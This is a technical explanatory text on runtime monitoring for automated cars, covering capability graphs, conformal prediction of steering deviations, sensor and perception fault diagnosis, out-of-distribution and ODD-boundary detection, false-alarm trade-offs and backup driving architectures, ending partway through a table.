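Changing lanes has its own graph, which includes a view to the rear. At 39 km/h, the car is 11 km/h slower than traffic doing 50, so a vehicle in the next lane gains about 12 metres on it during a four-second lane change. If dirt has also reduced the rear camera's range to 10 metres, the car must not change lanes. Its lower speed is part of the reason, because at 50 km/h the other vehicle would not be gaining on it.

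### The monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop

The graph is useful only if its results reach the software that makes driving decisions. Many designs use a loop that IBM researchers developed for large computer systems. For the dirty camera, it works as follows:

1. Monitor: measure how far the camera can see, along with conditions around the car.
2. Analyse: pass the 20 metres up the graph to obtain the limit of 39 km/h.
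3. Plan: choose to slow down and stay in the lane.
4. Execute: carry out the plan, then start again.

All four steps share a store of knowledge, which here includes the graph and its requirements. The usual abbreviation is therefore MAPE-K, with K for knowledge.

Nolte and colleagues compare several designs for vehicles. In one, by Törngren and colleagues, a supervisor watches the normal driving system and can switch to a reduced version of it. Nolte and colleagues object that the supervisor has no evident way to influence the normal system's decisions, for example by making it slow down early.

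*A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for the analysis step, built for the forward motion of a prototype from UNICARagil, a German research project on driverless vehicles. Each node in the monitor's graph has one of four grades: good, probably good, probably bad or bad. Experts write a rule for every combination of inputs. One rule grades speed control as bad if motion estimation is good, braking is probably good and acceleration is bad. Software turns the rules into a Bayesian network, which calculates the probability of each grade from the nodes below. The software then condenses the four probabilities into a score between 0 and 100 per cent.

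The monitor was tested on data recorded in the real vehicle and altered to imitate the failure of one or two of its four motors, and then a loss of positioning accuracy.

| Simulated trouble | Score for accelerating | Score for keeping speed |
|---|---|---|
| One motor fails | 63% | 54% |
| One motor fails, then positioning worsens | 63% | 34% |
| Two motors fail | 37% | Below 34% |
| Two motors fail, then positioning worsens | 37% | 27% |

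Schubert and colleagues suggest ruling out any manoeuvre that scores below 50 per cent. After the positioning trouble, stopping was the only manoeuvre left. It scored much higher than the others because it needs no acceleration and the test assumed perfect hydraulic brakes.

The scores have no physical meaning, so a score of 54 per cent can't be converted into a safe speed. The method also needs many rules. The powertrain node has five inputs with four grades each, which makes 1,024 combinations. The rules hold only for the one scenario tested. Schubert and colleagues regard the design as a template for early development and would not rely on expert intuition to supervise a released vehicle.

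### Conformal prediction of steering errors

A more useful output would be a distance. If the steering is damaged, the ADS needs an estimate of how far the car might stray from its planned path during a particular manoeuvre. A neural network can learn from simulations to predict this distance, but its predictions will sometimes be too low. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, adds a safety margin based on the network's past errors.

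Suppose engineers want a bound that holds in 90 per cent of cases:

1. They train the network on one set of simulated manoeuvres.
2. They run it on 99 new manoeuvres, the calibration runs. For each, they record the error, meaning the car's actual largest deviation minus the predicted one.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 8 centimetres.
4. On the road, they add this to every prediction. If the network predicts 20 centimetres, the bound is 28.

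In general, with n calibration runs and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 runs and a miss rate of 10 per cent, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The method works because the next manoeuvre's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 calibration errors. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This holds however bad the network is, but a bad network's large errors make the bounds too wide to be useful. With fewer than 99 calibration runs, the method can't give a finite 99 per cent bound, because that would require an error ranked beyond the largest one recorded.

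A fixed margin of 8 centimetres would be too wide for a healthy car and too narrow for a badly damaged one. Schubert and colleagues therefore use a version called conformalized quantile regression, in which the network predicts a lower and an upper limit for the deviation. The calibration error is the distance from the actual value to the nearer limit, with a negative sign if the value lies between the limits. The chosen error moves both limits outwards, or inwards if it is negative, though only the upper limit matters for safety.

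The data came from 20,000 simulated lane changes by MOBILE, a research vehicle whose four wheels can each steer, drive and brake independently. The runs combined 50 real road segments from Braunschweig with 20 sets of manoeuvre settings and 20 states of damage. The network received the lane's width and curvature, the speed and acceleration limits, and the remaining steering angle, steering rate and torque at each wheel. Calibration used 2,000 runs. On separate test runs, intervals with a 90 per cent target contained the actual deviation 88.4 per cent of the time, and those with a 99 per cent target contained it 99.1 per cent of the time.

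The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have drawn, so a result slightly below target doesn't contradict it. With only 99 calibration runs, the true coverage of a 90 per cent bound typically differs from its target by about three percentage points, and with 2,000 runs by less than one. The test sample adds further random variation to the measured coverage.

In one example, a car travelling at 50 km/h finds a stopped vehicle in its lane. Its front right wheel can turn through only 2 per cent of its normal range. At the narrowest point, the lane leaves 41 centimetres free on each side of the car. For a lane change with acceleration of up to 3 m/s², the 95 per cent bound on the car's deviation is 24 centimetres, so the car may go ahead under that bound, but under the 99 per cent bound of 53 centimetres it has to stop behind the obstacle. In the simulation, the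 actual deviation was 19 centimetres.

The guarantee holds only if new manoeuvres come from the same mixture of conditions as the calibration runs. Those runs were simulated without sensor noise or delays, so the guarantee does not apply to a real car without calibration data from real cars. Each road segment supplied 400 runs. If Schubert and colleagues split the data by run rather than by segment, the test included streets from the training data and is weaker evidence of how well the network performs on new ones. The network also needs correct information about the damage. If fault detection misses the weak wheel, the network calculates a bound for an undamaged car.

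### Equalized coverage

A guarantee that holds on average can also fail badly for one kind of damage. Suppose 90 per cent of the calibration runs involve mild faults and 10 per cent involve a nearly stuck front wheel. A bound that holds in 95 per cent of the mild cases and only 45 per cent of the severe ones still holds in 90 per cent overall. But a car with a nearly stuck front wheel has only the 45 per cent rate every time it manoeuvres.

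The published examples hint at this problem. Schubert and colleagues list results for the weak front wheel at five acceleration limits, and in two of them the actual deviation exceeds the 95 per cent bound. At the lowest limit, the bound was 3 centimetres and the deviation was 10. Five runs are too few to establish a pattern. Neither deviation would have taken the vehicle out of its lane.

Equalized coverage deals with this by calibrating each group separately. The network still learns from all the training data, but engineers sort the calibration errors by group and take a separate margin from each. For the stuck wheel, the margin comes only from runs with a stuck wheel. Each group needs at least 99 calibration runs for a finite 99 per cent bound.

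In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 33,300 simulated runs of the same vehicle, including lane following and lane changes. They set aside 4,000 runs each for calibration and testing. They used two groups, gentle and sharp curves, divided at a radius of about 330 metres. The target coverage was 90 per cent.

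| Test runs | Ordinary calibration | Equalized coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Gentle curves | 94.3% | 90.5% |
| Sharp curves | 84.8% | 90.8% |

With ordinary calibration, the intervals on sharp curves missed the true value about 1.5 times as often as they should have. Equalized coverage corrected this without reducing the overall result much.

Because the groups are kinds of road, these figures do not show that the bound holds equally well for every kind of damage. Reuter and colleagues also considered grouping by damage. In a statistical test for uneven scatter, the strongest signal came from cases in which at least two steering or torque limits had fallen to a tenth of normal or less, but the team chose curvature because it gave the best results after training. A manufacturer that wanted the guarantee to hold for a stuck wheel would have to make stuck wheels a separate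 group and check the bound there. Each further division leaves fewer calibration runs per group, so there can't be a group for every combination of faults.

Reuter and colleagues also show how the ADS could use the bounds. In their simulation, a heavily damaged car travelling at 50 km/h has to pass an obstacle, and any deviation of 67.5 centimetres or more counts as a failure. The bound is 45 centimetres for a gentle lane change and 87 for the most abrupt one, so the car can choose the gentle one. If every lane change failed the test, the car would start an MRM and stop in its lane, though the predictor can't guarantee that it will manage this stop.

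### Agreeing on what to measure

Both graphs and predictors depend on measurements from components that different teams or companies build. A camera team may not know that the planning software needs the camera's visible range, or may report it in a form that the planner can't use. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) set out a process for agreeing on these measurements, which they call performance indicators. They developed it in autotech.agil, a project with about 40 institutions that continued work on the UNICARagil vehicles.

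Safety engineers start from hazards. At a pedestrian crossing, for example, they want to know the probability that the car fails to detect a pedestrian. No vehicle can measure this directly while driving, so the perception software's developers propose substitutes, such as the disagreement between several neural networks processing the same scene, the weather, and the time of day. The developers also start from known faults, and may add a regular "heartbeat" signal that shows a computer is running, or the temperature of a camera that could overheat.

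Coordinators collect the proposed indicators in a shared log, with a description, unit, range of values and preferably the uncertainty for each. They merge duplicates, and system engineers then define how each indicator travels between components. If the engineers can't build that connection, the vehicle has to do without the indicator.

According to Schubert and colleagues, the process made responsibilities clearer during the project, but they don't compare it with another method or measure its effect on safety. The project did not achieve full traceability because its documentation tool could not formally link each connection to the safety requirement behind it.

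### Thresholds, missing abilities and learned driving

The process for agreeing on indicators does not set the thresholds at which a value becomes unacceptable. A threshold can come from a hazard analysis, as in the 2017 work by Nolte and colleagues. Their example is an unmanned vehicle that follows road workers along a motorway's hard shoulder at up to 10 km/h, protecting them from traffic. From 59 hazardous scenarios they derived 17 safety goals, one of which was to keep a safe distance from the left lane marking. They set this distance at 0.28 metres and required that the steering controller never overshoot by more than 0.28 metres. This assumes that the planned path runs at least 0.56 metres from the marking, since otherwise the largest permitted overshoot would bring the vehicle too close.

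This research contains no comparable set of derived thresholds for city driving. The 50 per cent limit in the expert-based monitor is the midpoint of its scale. In the lane-change study, Schubert and colleagues leave open who should choose between 95 and 99 per cent, although the choice determined whether the car changed lanes or stopped. More data can't settle that choice, because it depends on how much risk is acceptable. A very strict threshold also carries risks, because it makes the car stop in traffic more often.

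A threshold also needs a response and a deadline, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It lists wrong thresholds, outdated information and incomplete coverage among the ways monitors fail.

A particular weakness of ability graphs is that they can't register the loss of an ability nobody has listed, because they have no node for it. Reschka and colleagues point out that technical systems did not monitor suspicious sounds and vibrations, which a human driver would notice. If a wheel came loose, every node might therefore remain normal until the wheel affected the steering.

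Jatzkowski and colleagues report that experts forget crucial abilities and dependencies and have no clear way to tell when a graph is complete, so they propose generating graphs automatically from the ODD. Experts record once which abilities each element of a road scene requires, and software adds the relevant ones whenever that element occurs in the ODD. This prevents inconsistencies between graphs, but an omission from the experts' records would affect every graph. Jatzkowski and colleagues leave roadworks out of their own version for simplicity. *How to Drive* found no available graph of all the abilities that safe driving on public roads requires.

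Comparing the planned path with the one the car drove can reveal some unlisted problems, because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause. However, Reschka and colleagues object that the comparison comes too late, after the car has carried out at least one unsafe manoeuvre.

End-to-end driving systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands, are harder to fit into an ability graph. They may have no separate lane-perception component to which engineers can assign a performance level. Reuter and colleagues argue that such systems should still provide an interpretable account of their capabilities, so that people can trace the systems' decisions afterwards.

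Conformal prediction is easier to transfer because it needs only inputs and measured results. If the network outputs a path and a conventional controller follows it, engineers can bound the controller's deviation as before. This bound does not cover the path, which may lead towards a pedestrian the network has missed. If the network commands the steering directly, there may be no planned path to measure deviation from, and engineers would have to predict something else, such as the distance to the lane edge. They would also have to recalibrate after retraining the network, since its old errors no longer represent its new ones. Reuter and colleagues leave tests on learned driving systems to future work.

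## Detecting failed sensors, wrong perception and unsuitable conditions

An ability graph can lower a car's speed limit because of a dirty camera only after a monitor has detected the dirt. A timer can detect a dead sensor within a fraction of a second, but software errors in interpreting a working camera's images are much harder to detect and may go unnoticed unless another sensor covers the same area. Monitors can also raise false alarms, which can stop the car in traffic unnecessarily because there is no driver to overrule them.

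### Dead and frozen sensors

A lidar that delivers ten scans a second does so at regular intervals, so a simple timer can detect when it stops. If the monitor raises the alarm after two missing scans, it detects the failure in about 0.2 seconds, the time used in the earlier van example. Waiting for the second missing scan avoids an alarm every time one scan arrives late.

A frozen sensor keeps sending messages on schedule but repeats old data. If each message carries a running number, the monitor can recognise a repeated one. This check fails when a camera's image chip is stuck but the electronics behind it keep giving each image a new number. Comparing successive images can reveal that fault. Electronic noise changes a real image slightly from one frame to the next, even in a parked car, so two identical images in a row are suspicious.

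A camera covered in mud passes all these checks even though its images show almost nothing of the road. The images still arrive on time, with the right numbers and new noise in each one.

### Dirty and dazzled cameras

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, objects that conventional sensor monitoring reacts too late, because it waits for sensors to disagree or for the software that uses the images to perform worse. Aher's alternative is a neural network that assesses each camera image by itself. It estimates the severity of twelve kinds of degradation, such as fog, glare, motion blur and a blocked lens, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula then combines the severities s₁ to s₁₂ into one health score:

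H = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂

The exponent k is larger for more dangerous kinds of degradation. It is 1.84 for a blocked lens and 0.76 for image compression, so a severity of 0.3 gives a health score of 0.52 for the lens and 0.76 for compression. Aher classes any score below 0.6 as critical. Because the formula multiplies, eleven good readings cannot offset one bad one.

Real driving data rarely have severity labels, so Aher took street images from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and added the degradations in software. The estimated health score was off by 0.064 on average. Aher then increased each degradation in steps of 0.1 and ran a standard object detector, YOLOv8, on the same images. The monitor warned when the health score fell below 0.8, and Aher counted the detector as failing once its accuracy had dropped by a fifth.

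Seven of the twelve degradations made the detector fail, and in all seven the warning came before the failure, by 0.47 severity units on average. The margin was 0.9 for compression but only 0.1 for motion blur. A car that relied on the detector's own confidence would have had no advance warning.

These margins measure severity, not time. Fog may take ten minutes to go from a severity of 0.3 to 0.8, while a splash of mud does so at once. The monitor also gave warnings for the five degradations that never made the detector fail. Slowing down for those would have been unnecessary, at least for this detector.

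On real photographs of fog, rain and snow from another dataset, DAWN, the monitor identified the weather with a balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, of 84.2 per cent. This figure does not measure how often the monitor would raise a false alarm on a clear day with a clean lens. Aher acknowledges that too many false warnings would make the system less available. The monitor also assesses one image at a time, so it cannot tell a leaf blowing past from one stuck to the lens, and its twelve categories leave out dead pixels, passing wipers and ageing sensors.

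### What comparisons can and cannot identify

Perception software can miss a pedestrian even when a clean camera delivers a sharp image. The usual way to catch such errors is to compare modules that observe the same scene by different means. If the lidar module reports an obstacle 30 metres ahead and the camera module reports none, either the camera module has missed an obstacle or the lidar module has reported one that isn't there. The comparison cannot show which.

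With a radar module as well, the car can make three comparisons:

| Faulty module | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

Each row is different, so the pattern identifies the faulty module if only one is faulty. If lidar and radar both miss the same pedestrian, the pattern is the same as for a faulty camera, so the car rejects the camera, the only module that detected the pedestrian.

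The general rule comes from research on computers with many processors, which Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, apply to automated vehicles. In this model, modules test one another. A healthy module's verdicts are always correct, while a faulty module's verdicts may be right or wrong. A system is t-diagnosable if the verdicts always identify every faulty module, as long as there are no more than t of them. A system of n modules has this property exactly when it meets three conditions:

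1. n ≥ 2t + 1.
2. At least t other modules test each module.
3. For every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

The first condition means that healthy modules must outnumber faulty ones, so identifying one fault takes at least three modules. Three modules that all test one another also meet the other conditions.

Antonante and colleagues illustrate the second condition with five modules in a ring, each testing the next. Five modules satisfy the first condition for identifying two faults, but each module has only one tester. If module 1 is faulty, its test of module 2 is unreliable, and no other module tests module 2. The ring can therefore identify one fault but not two.

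The third condition excludes systems that split into isolated groups. Four modules that test one another only in two separate pairs meet the first two conditions for a single fault. But if the modules in one pair disagree, the other pair's tests cannot show which of the two is wrong.

Identifying the faulty module matters because the car can then ignore it and keep driving with the others. Just knowing that something is wrong may be enough to justify a stop.

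### Finding the faulty module in simulation

Real comparisons are less reliable than those in the model, because a test can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a later method that allows for these errors. Engineers list the ways each module and its output can fail, and link each test to the failures it should reveal. When some tests fail, software looks for the combination of failures that best explains all the test results.

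The simplest version picks the smallest set of failures that could have produced the failed tests. A probabilistic version, called a factor graph, also uses how reliable each test is. Suppose a test compares two outputs. If it detects a fault in output i with probability dᵢ and raises a false alarm about a healthy output with probability aᵢ, then the chance that it passes when output 1 is wrong and output 2 is right is

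(1 − d₁)(1 − a₂).

With d₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = 0.02, the test passes about 10 per cent of the time even when the fault is present. The software learns such probabilities from past data, then searches for the most likely set of failures given all the test results.

Antonante and colleagues applied this to Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. The simulated car had a lidar, a camera and a radar, each with its own obstacle detector, and a fourth module that fused their results. Three tests compared the outputs in each of the six possible pairs. The first checked for missing or extra obstacles, the second for positions that differed by 2.5 metres or more, and the third for different classifications. All 18 tests ran every 0.3 seconds. The ten scenarios included an overturned lorry, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked lorry, and two turkeys on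 the road.

The table compares the factor graph with two simple rules on 165 test samples. Identification accuracy is the share of correct judgements about individual failures, and detection accuracy is the share of correct judgements about whether anything was wrong.

| Method | Identification | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| After a failed test, blame the less reliable module | 92.4% | 89.1% |
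| After a failed test, blame both modules | 84.8% | 89.1% |

The factor graph made only 24 more correct identification judgements out of 2,640 (16 per sample) than the rule that assigns the fault to the less reliable module. It did worse than both rules at detection because it sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. The simpler method might therefore be better for a car that only needs to detect when it should stop.

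A detector can also have high accuracy yet miss many faults, because most outputs are correct. For the modules' outputs alone, the factor graph reached 96.7 per cent accuracy but found only 67 per cent of the faults. Of the faults it reported, 85 per cent were real.

The guarantees depend on what a passed test means. If every test fails whenever something it covers is wrong, the 18 tests can identify up to five simultaneous failures. If a test may pass when everything it covers is wrong, for example because both detectors miss the same obstacle, the number falls to three. If a test may pass whenever anything it covers is wrong, the number falls to zero. Antonante and colleagues describe this last kind of test as the easiest to build.

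In an extra scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 metres per second and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view while still in the car's path, and the lidar and camera both failed to detect it. The alarm ended because the sensor outputs no longer conflicted, and it resumed when the deer re-entered the radar's view. In ten repetitions in different light and weather, the first alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms.

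A car that treated the end of the alarm as an all-clear might have accelerated towards the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest improving the test by predicting that an obstacle probably still exists after it leaves a sensor's view.

### A comparison on a real car

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system installed in a Volkswagen ID.3. Its function monitor compares the objects reported by a camera-based network with those reported by a lidar-based one. The monitor ignores everything outside a zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. Without the zone, the monitor would often raise false alarms when the networks disagreed about distant objects that pose no danger.

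In a car park, the team placed a box bearing a poster of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network registered a few points but did not classify them. The monitor triggered an emergency stop once the box was inside the zone. It could not identify the faulty network by majority vote because the test used only two networks, whereas the full design uses several. Stopping was still reasonable because the box was in the vehicle's way.

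The design also includes a simpler backup for perception, which groups lidar points into shapes and treats rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. It uses no learned network, so gaps in training data should not affect it. Aslam and colleagues did not test the switch to this backup. They evaluated the design's two monitors qualitatively, in one staged scenario each, and reported no detection or false-alarm rates. Their evaluation therefore shows that the comparison can run on a real car, but not how reliable it is.

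### Scenes unlike the training data

Comparisons work poorly when a scene is new to every network involved. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise such scenes by measuring how far the data differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats what the network has learned as an approximation of the ODD, so some situations inside the ODD can be outside the network's experience. A person lying in the road on a dry afternoon is an example. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of aircraft landing systems, also notes that the limits of the training data and the ODD do not always align. A car may therefore need a monitor for each.

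One common method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. When trained only on ordinary street scenes, it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly, so engineers can measure novelty by comparing the original with the reconstruction.

Aslam and colleagues use autoencoders and a related technique in their second monitor, the "anomaly monitor". In a test with a person lying on the ground in front of the car, the monitor marked the person as an anomaly and triggered an emergency stop. The team then retrained the perception network with data from this encounter and repeated the scene. This time the network recognised a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm. Recognising the same scene again is much easier than recognising a different person in a different position, so the repeated test provides little evidence of how well the retraining generalises.

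Novelty is also only a rough guide to error. An unusual advertisement on a bus may be new to the network but harmless, while the network may miss an ordinary pedestrian. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, measured the difference between novelty and error with LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car. They rated each monitor by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad frame a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect monitor would get 1.

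The best measure of novelty inside the network scored 0.729. A monitor trained on the network's actual errors, using the same kind of internal data, scored 0.780. One that used only features of the finished lane map, such as curvature and confidence, scored 0.825.

### Monitors for end-to-end driving models

An end-to-end model may not produce separate lidar and camera results to compare, but a monitor can learn which patterns in the model's internal data tend to precede a failure. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for three driving models and tested it on 44 simulated routes. It uses the models' internal data on other road users, the car's own motion and the road to estimate the risk that within two seconds the car will collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route.

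The results below use an alarm threshold at which the monitor raises a false alarm in about 5 per cent of the frames that do not precede a failure.

| Driving model | Failures with a warning | Average warning time when there was one |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 73% | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 71% | 1.7 s |

Liang and colleagues count missed failures as zero seconds, which lowers their average warning times to between 0.7 and 1.2 seconds.

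With 1.4 seconds of warning, a car heading for a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h is about 19 metres away. If it immediately brakes at 4 m/s², it still hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h. To stop in time, it must brake harder, for example at 8 m/s².

The false alarms are an even bigger obstacle. The simulation runs at 20 frames a second, so a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means the monitor wrongly flags about one frame every second. Many of these frames probably occur in clusters, but the rate is still far too high for a monitor that triggers emergency stops.

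Liang and colleagues also chose these thresholds using the test routes themselves, which a manufacturer could not do for future journeys. With thresholds fixed in advance, their monitor detected 44 per cent of DriveTransformer's failures. A simpler monitor, which checks whether the model's successive plans and commands are consistent, detected 60 per cent with slightly fewer false alarms.

Advani and colleagues also question whether internal data are necessary. They tested VAD on recorded drives and counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was off by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor using the model's internal planning data scored 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal data did not clearly improve the score. This comparison could favour a monitor that uses the planned path, because the definition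 of failure depends on that path. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it with other definitions, such as contact with the road edge, and again found no clear benefit from the internal data.

A monitor that needs only the car's motion and planned path is convenient for a manufacturer because it is easier to keep separate from the driving model. But if the model misses a pedestrian and plans a path through them, that path may look normal to the monitor.

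### Recognising the edge of the ODD

Some ODD limits are easy to check on board, while others require the same kind of perception that the monitor is supposed to protect.

| Condition | How a car could measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area | Satellite positioning and a map | Tall buildings disturb the position |
| Daylight | Clock and light sensor | Few |
| Rain | Rain sensor, lidar reflections | Intensity is only approximate |
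| Slippery road | Wheel slip during braking or acceleration | Little information until the tyres are under load |
| Roadworks | Cameras and lidar | Many different layouts |

Building separate detectors for hundreds of conditions would take a lot of work. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether general vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, could replace them. They collected ten photographs for each of 232 conditions, such as types of road marking, signs and weather. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 73 per cent of them. The team considers that too low for a stand-alone sensor in the car, but useful for checking routes in advance. These models are well behind the best available at the end of 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what newer ones could do.

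A second test, on street scenes with coarser categories, showed a trade-off between missed objects and false reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98 per cent of the labelled objects, but 29 per cent of its reports were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 92 per cent, and 18 per cent of its reports were wrong. Ünal and colleagues preferred GPT-4o, partly because a false report that the car has left its ODD can trigger an unnecessary fallback, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

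According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a manufacturer of automated trucks would have to show that the truck classifies each condition correctly, determines from the classifications that it has left the ODD, and then starts an MRM. One proposed indicator for the first step is the proportion of snowfalls that the truck fails to detect. To measure this in service, the operator needs an independent record of when it snowed, because the truck's own data will not contain the snowfalls it missed.

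### Narrowing the permitted domain while driving

A car can narrow its ODD when something fails. Brettin and colleagues describe a proposal by Colwell and others for a "restricted operational domain", the part of the ODD in which a vehicle can still drive with the equipment that works. If a fault shortens a car's sensor range to 60 metres, the earlier calculation gives a top speed of 72 km/h. The restricted domain would then exclude roads where traffic moves faster than that, and the route planner could take the car home on slower streets. An ability graph limits manoeuvres in a similar way, but the restricted domain also determines which roads the car may enter.

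A related proposal by Koopman and others divides the ODD into many smaller "µ-ODDs", each with its own driving behaviour. On an icy road, for instance, the car would drive more slowly and carefully. Dividing the ODD this way makes it more important to identify conditions correctly, since a car that mistakes ice for a wet road would apply the wrong behaviour while still inside its overall ODD.

Monitoring can also prompt the car to act before it reaches a limit, as *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Suppose the ODD requires at least 60 metres of visibility, fog is reducing visibility by 10 metres a minute, and the nearest suitable stopping place is two minutes away. The car has to set off for the stopping place by the time visibility falls to 80 metres. If it waits until visibility falls to 60 metres, it will carry out its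 whole fallback in conditions it was not designed for.

### Why an undetected exit is worse than a detected fault

When the car detects a fault, it can follow a response that engineers have designed and tested, but if it leaves the ODD without detecting the exit, it carries on at normal speed. Its perception, monitors and MRM may also fail to protect it later, because engineers tested them for conditions inside the ODD.

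Brettin and colleagues examine this problem for a car that a remote driver steers through roadworks outside the ODD. If the connection fails, the remote driver can no longer control the car, and the ADS may not be able to perform a proper MRM. The car is then in an undefined state and might drive into the workers or brake so hard that another vehicle hits it from behind. A car that leaves its ODD without detecting it is in a similar position, although nobody decided to take it there. Unrecognised roadworks could realistically cause this, and closed lanes have already led to recalls at Waymo.

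Leaving the ODD can also disable several safeguards at once. Thick fog may hide a stopped lorry from both camera and lidar, so both show an empty road and comparing them raises no alarm. This is a common-cause failure even though no component is broken. A separate measurement of visibility could reveal the problem without detecting the lorry.

### False alarms and missed faults

A monitor that checks often can raise frequent false alarms even if its error rate is very low. Suppose a monitor makes ten checks a second and wrongly reports a fault in 1 check in 10,000. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it averages 3.6 false alarms an hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have 36,000 false alarms a day.

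One remedy is to respond only after three alarms in a row. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is one in a trillion. A car would then have one false alarm in about 28 million hours of driving.

But errors are rarely independent. If low sun dazzles the camera in one check, it will probably still do so a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after each false alarm there is a 90 per cent chance that the next check is also wrong. The 3.6 false checks an hour then come in runs of ten on average, which makes 0.36 runs an hour. Since 81 per cent of the runs last at least three checks, the rule removes only about one in five, and the car still responds to a false alarm about every three and a half hours.

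The rule also delays the response to real faults. At ten checks a second, waiting for two more results takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. With the 0.3-second interval that Antonante and colleagues used, the delay is 0.6 seconds. In the van example, the longer delay would raise the time before braking from 0.5 to 1.1 seconds, and the car would stop about 60 centimetres from the van instead of 9 metres.

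If the monitor misses some faults, the delay grows. With a 67 per cent chance of detecting a fault in each check, the chance of detecting it in all of the first three checks is only 30 per cent. On average it takes about seven checks to get three detections in a row, or roughly two seconds at 0.3-second intervals. These figures assume that misses are independent, but the deer case shows that they can come in runs.

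Whether an alarm justifies a stop depends on how likely it is to be real. Let P be that probability, F the harm from a needless stop and M the harm from ignoring a real fault. Stopping is the better choice if the expected harm from ignoring the alarm, P × M, exceeds the expected harm from a needless stop, (1 − P) × F, which means

P > F / (F + M).

If ignoring a real fault is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever P, the probability that the fault is real, is above about 1 per cent. Suppose real faults occur once in 1,000 hours. At 3.6 false alarms an hour, there are 3,600 false alarms for each real fault, so P is about 0.03 per cent. On these figures, the car should not stop because of one alarm alone, even though the monitor is right in 9,999 out of 10,000 checks.

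A milder response needs less evidence because F is smaller. Aher suggests keeping a greater distance from the vehicle ahead when the camera is degraded and reserving an MRM for critical scores. Slowing down also gives the monitor time for further checks before the car has to commit to a stop.

A second monitor of a different kind helps more than repeating the same check. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of real faults and gives a false alarm in 1 check in 10,000. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, an alarm from both raises the probability of a real fault from 0.03 per cent to about 71 per cent, easily enough to justify stopping. If low sun or heavy rain can mislead both monitors, the second alarm is much weaker evidence. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the monitors fail together, because their separate error rates do not show this.

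## Handing control from the main driving system to a backup

When a monitor indicates that a level 4 car's main driving system is no longer reliable, another machine may have to take over steering and braking within a fraction of a second. The car needs a backup system that can at least stop it, a way to judge which system to follow, and a switch between them. Two computers rarely fail in the same ten seconds, but the protection is weaker than that suggests, because one event can disable both and the backup may already be broken when the car needs it.

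### Four subsystems and their signals

In 2020 the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed dividing a driving system into four subsystems. *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, a TrustMotion article by a researcher at the supplier TTTech, explains the division. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) describe the signals in more detail in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*.

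| Subsystem | Task | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Drives the car in normal operation | Its planned path and commands, to the monitoring and decision subsystems |
| Fallback | Continuously plans an MRM | Its own path and commands, to the same two subsystems |
| Monitoring | Checks both plans against its own model of the surroundings | A verdict on each plan, to the decision subsystem |
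| Decision | Selects which commands to follow | The selected commands, to the steering, motor and brakes, and a copy of what it received, to the monitoring subsystem |

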